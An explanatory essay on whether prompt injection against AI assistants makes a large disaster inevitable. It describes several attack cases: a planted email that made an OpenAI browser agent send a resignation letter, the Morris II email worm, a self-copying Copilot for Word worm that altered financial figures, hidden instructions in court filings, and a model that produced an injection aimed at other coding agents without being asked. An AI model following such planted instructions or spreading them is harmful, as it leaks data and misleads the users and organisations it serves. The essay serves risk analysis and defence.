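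A user who turns on Lockdown Mode can still use ChatGPT to write and to analyse uploaded documents. They lose live search results, deep research, the shopping and finance features, and the agent that acts for them on websites. Users can turn the mode off for a single chat when they need one of these features, but that chat then has only the default protections while ChatGPT does the kind of work the stricter ones were designed for.

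## Does an unfixed flaw make a large disaster inevitable?

An unfixed flaw does not make a large disaster inevitable. More hijackings are almost certain as long as attackers can deceive language models, but a large disaster would also require one hijacked assistant to have access to a great many people's data, or one attack to hijack a great many assistants before anyone stops it. Companies and users can make both less likely. Still, a disaster is a realistic possibility, because flaws in older software have led to failures that harmed tens of millions of people.

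### The argument in steps

The case for inevitability goes like this:

1. Attackers can deceive language models, and nobody knows how to prevent this completely.
2. More people use assistants each year and give them more access.
3. Attackers become more skilled and have more to gain.
4. Given enough time, one attack will therefore cause a large-scale failure.

Bruce Schneier stated the first step strongly in August 2025, writing that there were "zero agentic AI systems that are secure against these attacks" and that most developers seemed to be pretending the problem wasn't there (quoted in Willison, 2025). Another passage, which Willison (2025) quoted that October, described weaknesses in the usual remedies. Attackers can imitate the markers around outside text or claim that their text comes from a higher-priority source, and adding a second model gives them a second target.

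Models have become much harder to deceive since then, but none has a perfect record. The point about second models is weaker, because in designs like CaMeL the model that reads a stranger's text has no tools. The first step therefore shows that some attacks will succeed, but not that a successful attacker can do whatever they like.

Good evidence supports the second step. In August 2026, for example, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on most plans for Claude Code, its coding agent. In this mode, software, rather than the user, approves or blocks most of the agent's actions.

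As for the third step, criminals sell tools for injection and, as Mascellino reported, put hidden instructions in phishing emails. Some attackers have motives other than theft. *Mitigating The Risks Of Prompt Injection* (Smith, 2026) describes two attempts to influence court cases. Lawyers in Brazil added a line to a petition telling the court's AI system to contest it only superficially, but the system flagged and blocked the line. In Connecticut, a man representing himself used hidden white text in his filings to tell any AI reviewer to agree with him. The court said it didn't use AI to review filings, but he still lost the right to file electronically.

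Attackers may also need less skill of their own. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute tested the hacking abilities of several models with their developers' cyber safeguards switched off. According to Willison's summary of the institute's report on what went wrong, an agent running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted a real open-source project, apparently by mistake. Its attempts included a hidden instruction aimed at other coding agents. The institute knew of no real-world harm, but the case shows that a model can produce an injection without being asked.

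### A worm that waits

In *I'm Worried About a Prompt Injection Worm*, the security writer Daniel Miessler (2026) combines these steps into a specific forecast. He imagines an attacker who spends months or years collecting email addresses and other places where an assistant might read a message, then waits until most people have connected AI to their mail, which Miessler expects in late 2026 or early 2027. He also expects freely available models to match GPT-6 or Anthropic's Fable 5 by then, which would help the attacker prepare injections that no developer has seen. Each injection would send out the victim's data and then forward itself to the victim's contacts.

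The claim that attackers are waiting is the least convincing part of the argument. It would explain why no such attack has happened, but a simpler explanation would be that nobody has been able to carry one out. Waiting is also risky for an attacker, because developers keep retraining their models and a stored injection may stop working. A less patient rival could also attack first and alert everyone.

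Miessler himself points out that the sudden version has a drawback for attackers, because people would quickly change their passwords if stolen data appeared everywhere at once. A smaller theft could go unnoticed for months if the thieves used the passwords quietly. Criminals who want money may therefore prefer the quiet version, though a government that wants disruption might not.

### Why a quiet record can mislead

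Willison (2026), in *LLM predictions for 2026, shared with Oxide and Friends*, forecast a "Challenger disaster" for the security of coding agents within a year. The worst case he described was also a worm, which would infect programmers' computers and add itself to the software packages they publish. He admitted that he predicts a headline-grabbing injection attack every six months and that it never happens. In August he repeated the forecast and said he hoped to be proved wrong by the end of the year. The tampering with Cline in February resembled part of his worst case, but the added program didn't spread itself, and no hijacking made public by early December came closer to what he described.

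The forecast takes its name from an essay by the security researcher Johann Rehberger, which Willison (2025) discussed. Rehberger borrows the term "normalization of deviance" from Diane Vaughan, a sociologist who studied the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. Seals in the shuttle's booster rockets had been damaged on earlier flights without causing an accident, and managers came to accept the damage as normal. Rehberger thinks companies are doing the same with AI, relaxing their precautions further as each uneventful month makes an unsafe practice seem safer.

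A record without incidents is evidence of safety, but only under similar conditions. Someone who has run an agent 1,000 times without trouble can be fairly confident that fewer than about 0.3 per cent of similar runs go wrong. If nobody attacked the agent during those runs, that figure has little bearing on what happens when it is under attack.

Some experimental evidence suggests that people stop checking. Anthropic reported a study in which 1,053 paid developers used a coding agent and, partway through, received a request to approve a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6 per cent refused, whereas auto mode would have blocked 89 per cent of the commands. The developers may have been less careful than they would be with their own files, but the gap is large enough to support replacing frequent approval requests with automated checks.

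Anthropic also paid an outside company, Trajectory Labs, to test auto mode in 72 injection scenarios, and none of 720 attempts succeeded. Later that month Rehberger reported an attack on auto mode that he said worked 80 per cent of the time. The attack made Claude Code run a harmful program hidden among files it had downloaded. In a few runs Claude noticed the program and tried to stop it, but auto mode blocked the command.

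Willison acknowledged, after a reader objected, that this wasn't a classic prompt injection, because Claude wasn't following a stranger's instructions. But the user would have been no better off, and the clean score in 72 scenarios hadn't predicted the problem. One precaution that doesn't depend on predicting the next trick is Rehberger's recommendation to run unattended agents in a sandbox, an isolated environment with limited network access and without the user's passwords.

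### Does a small risk become a certainty in time?

The last step of the argument relies on time. About seven six-month periods passed between April 2023 and the end of 2026 without a known large disaster. If the chance of one were 50 per cent in every period, a run that long without a disaster would happen less than 1 per cent of the time. If the chance were 5 per cent, such a run would happen about 70 per cent of the time.

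The record so far is therefore strong evidence against the most alarming forecasts, but it is consistent with a modest, steady risk. If the risk were 5 per cent every six months, the chance of at least one disaster within ten years would be 64 per cent, and it would approach 100 per cent after that.

However, the risk doesn't have to stay the same. If it starts at 5 per cent per half-year and defenders halve it every year, the total chance of a disaster never exceeds about 18 per cent. If access grows faster than defences improve, the total could rise more quickly than it would if the risk stayed constant. These percentages are only illustrations, and nobody has measured the real ones, but they show that an unfixed flaw makes disaster inevitable only if the yearly risk stays high enough.

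### OpenAI's comparison with online scams

In December 2025 OpenAI wrote that prompt injection, much like online scams, was "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'", but that it was optimistic about reducing the risk. It planned to find new attacks before criminals did, train its models against them, and send the retrained models to users quickly. OpenAI has some advantages over attackers, since it can inspect its own models, read reasoning that it hides from outsiders, and spend more on computing than most attackers can.

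OpenAI gave an example from Atlas, its browser. An automated attacker planted an email in a test user's inbox. When the user asked the agent to write an out-of-office reply, the agent instead sent the user's chief executive a resignation letter. After OpenAI used the attack to improve the agent's defences, the agent noticed the instruction in the email and asked the user what to do. By the time of the announcement, OpenAI had released a model retrained against newly discovered attacks to every Atlas user.

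Outside experts were less optimistic. Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI says prompt injections that can trick AI browsers like ChatGPT Atlas*, quoted Charlie Eriksen of Aikido Security, who said such testing catches obvious failures but doesn't "change the underlying dynamic". He wanted much clearer limits on what agents may do and whose instructions they follow. Until then, he doubted AI browsers were worth the risk for everyday users.

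The Decoder objected to OpenAI's comparison of prompt injection to scams. Scams exploit human weaknesses such as trust and inattention, and people can learn to be more careful. The weakness behind prompt injection is in the model, so only the company that makes the model can repair it. The magazine argued that OpenAI's comparison shifts responsibility to users, or at least implies that people should tolerate agents that fall for scams.

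The Decoder is right about responsibility. Training users wouldn't change how ChatGPT reads an email, and the study of dangerous commands suggests that asking users to catch its mistakes doesn't work well either. The resignation letter also isn't much like a scam, since a human assistant would be unlikely to resign on their employer's behalf because a line in an email told them to.

Other attacks fit the comparison better. The email that falsely claims approval for a refund could fool a person just as easily.

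A technical flaw isn't necessarily harder to manage than a human one, though. A company can't retrain a hundred million people overnight, but it can replace the model they all use. Sharing a model also adds risk, because a text that hijacks one copy may hijack many others, while a scam has to deceive each person separately. OpenAI's comparison leaves out both the advantage and the risk of a shared model.

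Managing prompt injection only as well as scams are managed would also be a modest achievement. The FBI received 21,442 complaints of business email fraud in 2024, with reported losses of about $2.8 billion, or roughly $129,000 per complaint. Prompt injection could cause similar total losses every year without any single event that people would call a disaster.

### An invented example

Suppose 100 million people use an assistant, each person's assistant reads one hostile text a year, and 0.2 per cent of those texts work. Attackers then succeed 200,000 times a year. The success rate is close to the best published results for recent models, but the other numbers are invented.

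A successful attack only means that the assistant followed the planted instruction. Suppose 30 per cent of the hijacked assistants can reach something worth stealing, and 20 per cent of those can send it out without asking the user. That leaves 12,000 thefts. If the developer blocks most of the ways out, so that the 20 per cent falls to 2 per cent, there are 1,200 thefts. Making the model ten times as resistant would have the same effect. So a company can reduce the harm a lot even if it can't improve its model.

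Even the 200,000 successful attacks might not amount to one large failure, because they would need a shared cause, such as one planted text or one fault in a product. "Prompt injection" is too broad to count as that cause, just as people don't treat all phishing as one event.

The same average success rate can describe very different situations. Suppose attackers write 500 different texts and send each to 200,000 assistants:

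| | Texts that work | Assistants hijacked by each working text | Total hijacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scattered successes | All 500 | 400 of 200,000 | 200,000 |
| Shared weakness | 1 of 500 | All 200,000 | 200,000 |

In the first case there are 500 small campaigns, and blocking one hardly reduces the total harm. In the second, a single text causes all the harm, so blocking it would prevent all of it. Reality is probably between the two, because copies of a model respond similarly but their users have different requests, files and settings.

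Speed matters most in the second case. If the attacker sent the working text out evenly over a year, about 550 assistants would fall for it each day, and a repair after three days would limit the total to about 1,600. If the attacker sent it to everyone within an hour, the same repair would come too late for all 200,000.

A large failure can also start with a single assistant that has access to a database about millions of people. How quickly the flaw is fixed then matters much less than how much access the assistant has.

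### Injections that spread themselves

An attacker doesn't need to send every malicious message if hijacked assistants pass the attack on. Cohen and colleagues tested this in 2024 with a worm, a self-copying instruction they called Morris II, using mock email assistants and 2,000 messages from 20 Enron employees. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, about one in five messages from hijacked assistants took over another assistant in one set-up. The recipient didn't have to click on anything, but the software had to store the message automatically and retrieve it later. The experiment showed that such a worm is feasible, but nobody has reported one spreading through public email.

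An outbreak grows only if each hijacked assistant takes over more than one other on average. To do that, it would have to send more than five messages to assistants that will process them if one in five succeeds, and more than 500 if 0.2 per cent succeed.

*AgentWorm* (2026) models what happens when operators clean up infected agents while the worm is still spreading. In the model, the infected share of the network settles at:

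1 − *c*/*s*, where *s* = ln(1 + *kp*) and *c* = −ln(1 − *r*)

Here *k* is the number of other agents each agent contacts per cycle, *p* is the chance that a contact passes on the infection, and *r* is the share of infected agents cleaned per cycle. With five contacts and half of the infected agents cleaned per cycle, 37 to 58 per cent of agents stay infected, depending on the language model they use.

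That projection depends on very high success rates. The formula implies that *p* was between about 40 and 84 per cent. With the same five contacts, the outbreak dies out if *p* is below 20 per cent and operators clean half the agents per cycle. If they clean only 5 per cent, it dies out when *p* is below about 1 per cent. The model also assumes that every agent has the same number of contacts. Because it assumes that a cleaned agent can catch the same infection again, it leaves out a repair that protects every agent permanently.

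A large address book could make up for a worm's low success rate. An infected agent that reaches 500 others per cycle with a 0.2 per cent success rate infects as many, on average, as one that reaches five with a 20 per cent success rate. Limiting how many people an assistant can write to without approval would therefore slow a worm even if the model remained just as easy to deceive.

### The worm in Word

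A self-copying injection has also worked in Microsoft's Copilot in Word, a widely used product. Håkon Måløy, a Norwegian data scientist, described it in En Klype Salt's *Context Collapse, Part 3* (2026). Users can give Copilot other documents as sources when drafting a report. Måløy showed that hidden instructions in one of those documents could make Copilot alter the new report and copy the instructions into it. A colleague who later used that report as a source would pass them on again, even if the original document no longer existed.

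In the demonstration, Copilot halved the financial figures in a report. The user doesn't always have to choose the infected document, because Copilot can find it while searching their OneDrive files, according to iTnews' *Microsoft can't kill dogged researcher's Copilot for Word worm*.

Microsoft had plenty of warning:

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 6 March | Måløy reported the attack to Microsoft |
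| 3 April | Microsoft released a new editing feature as a first fix |
| 9 April | The original wording failed, but a new version of the attack worked |
| 14 July | Microsoft switched Copilot in Word to a newer model, GPT-5.5 |
| 15 July | Måløy made the attack work again, this time on the still newer GPT-5.6 |
| 28 July | He published his findings, without the wording, while the attack still worked |

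This is a vulnerability in a live product with no known victims. An attack using it would probably spread more slowly than an email worm, since it moves only when people reuse documents. But the slow spread could make it harder to notice, and a wrong figure in a report looks like an ordinary mistake. The case also gives reason to doubt that rapid repairs will be enough. Microsoft knew exactly what the attack did and had 144 days to fix it, yet both of its fixes failed within a week.

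### When central repair works

Microsoft did better with a different fault that Måløy had found, which let a web page plant an unwanted entry in Copilot's memory. It repaired the fault for every customer without their having to do anything. A third set of faults let attackers manipulate Copilot in Outlook by email, for instance by making it put internal material into a reply to them. iTnews reported that the repair for these faults works only if a company has turned on a setting that marks messages from external senders. Some companies will presumably leave it off.

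Anthropic also fixed a flaw centrally in 2026. Claude's web tool has strict rules about which addresses it may open, but Ayush Paul found a way around them that leaked a user's name, home city and employer. Anthropic tightened the rules, and the method stopped working. As with the repairs to current browsers and chatbots, changing ordinary software was more dependable than changing the model.

A provider can also limit an outbreak before it understands the cause. It could stop all its assistants from sending messages for a few hours, or delete a known planted text wherever it appears. Nobody could do this for the computers that earlier worms infected, and the same is true today of open models that people run on their own machines.

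Central repair depends on someone noticing the attack, so it protects much better against Miessler's loud attack than against his quiet one.

### What happened with older flaws

SQL injection, phishing and email worms have all caused failures on a very large scale:

| Type of attack | Case | Scale |
|---|---|---|
| SQL injection | Heartland, a payment processor, 2008 | About 130 million card numbers |
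| SQL injection | MOVEit, a program for transferring files, 2023 | More than 2,000 organisations |
| Phishing | Anthem, a US health insurer, announced in 2015 | Records of nearly 79 million people |
| Email worm | ILOVEYOU, 2000 | Tens of millions of computers, by common estimates |

SQL injection has a complete fix, parameterised queries, which programmers had known about for many years. Criminals still found a place in MOVEit where the developers had left the flaw open, and they began stealing data about four days before the maker released a repair. Every organisation that relied on the program was exposed at once. So even a perfect remedy for prompt injection wouldn't rule out a disaster unless every company applied it everywhere.

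Phishing has no complete fix, and most of its harm comes from a very large number of separate losses. The Anthem breach was an exception. An employee of a subsidiary opened an ordinary phishing email, and from there the intruders reached a database covering tens of millions of people. The breach was so large because of the access they gained. OpenAI's comparison with scams is therefore less reassuring, since a flaw that companies mostly manage can still cause a catastrophe when one account gives access to too much.

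The ILOVEYOU worm spread quickly because it used its victims' own contacts. It arrived as an attachment to what looked like a love letter, and opening it sent copies to everyone in the user's Outlook address book. Microsoft responded with an update that blocked attachments containing programs and warned users when other software tried to read their contacts. This limited the harm such a message could do, even though people were still just as curious about love letters. The update didn't end the problem, because later worms such as Mydoom, in 2004, spread in other ways.

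These cases make a large failure through assistants more believable, but they don't show how likely one is. People remember them because they were disasters, and many other flaws never led to one. The cases do suggest that a few years without a disaster are weak evidence of safety. Researchers first described SQL injection in 1998, ten years before the Heartland theft, and indirect prompt injection got its name only in 2023.

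### Who could change the outcome?

Users and their employers decide much of what an assistant can reach. OpenAI advises people to keep its browser agent logged out of their accounts when a task doesn't need them, and to give it narrow requests instead of telling it to read their email and do whatever seems necessary. In the invented example, following this advice lowers the share of assistants that can reach something valuable below 30 per cent. It also makes an agent less attractive, so many people won't follow the advice.

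Gartner, a research firm that advises large companies, went further in December 2025 and recommended that organisations block AI browsers for the foreseeable future. A ban works well on the devices a company controls, and it can be lifted when products improve. But employees who find AI browsers useful may use them at home, where the company can't see what happens to its data.

Official guidance is mostly less drastic. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre advises developers to plan for the model being deceived, which in practice means giving it fewer and less powerful tools. The Decoder reports that Germany's information security agency, the BSI, has also warned about these attacks. Neither agency's advice is legally binding.

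Insurers can make carelessness more expensive. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for many US insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies from January 2026. A company whose policy has such an exclusion must cover the excluded losses itself, which gives it a reason to limit what its assistants can do. If it can't pay, the victims may get nothing. Separate cyber insurance may still cover some of these losses, so the effect will vary by company.

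Liability would put more of the cost on the companies that build assistants, which The Decoder says should bear the responsibility. The EU's revised product liability rules, which cover products sold after 9 December 2026, explicitly treat software as a product. People can claim compensation if a defective program destroys or corrupts their private data. The listed harms don't include a leak on its own, so the rules apply more clearly to an agent that deletes someone's photos than to one that forwards their mail.

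The EU's AI Act, in force since 1 August 2024, requires high-risk systems to resist attempts to manipulate them through their inputs or training data. That duty doesn't apply yet because the Act applies in stages, and an ordinary mailbox assistant isn't normally classed as high-risk.

The Cyber Resilience Act is likely to matter more for assistants in browsers and other installed software, although it may not cover assistants that people use only through a website. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report vulnerabilities that attackers are actively exploiting, with a first warning within 24 hours. These reports could reveal some thefts that companies might otherwise keep to themselves, if the companies notice them.

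From 11 December 2027, the Act will also require manufacturers to provide security updates and to sell products without known exploitable vulnerabilities. Regulators will then have to decide how the vulnerability rule applies to a browser agent whose own maker says attackers will probably always be able to deceive it some of the time. If they read the rule strictly, companies would have to limit what a deceived agent can do, since they can't guarantee that it won't be deceived.
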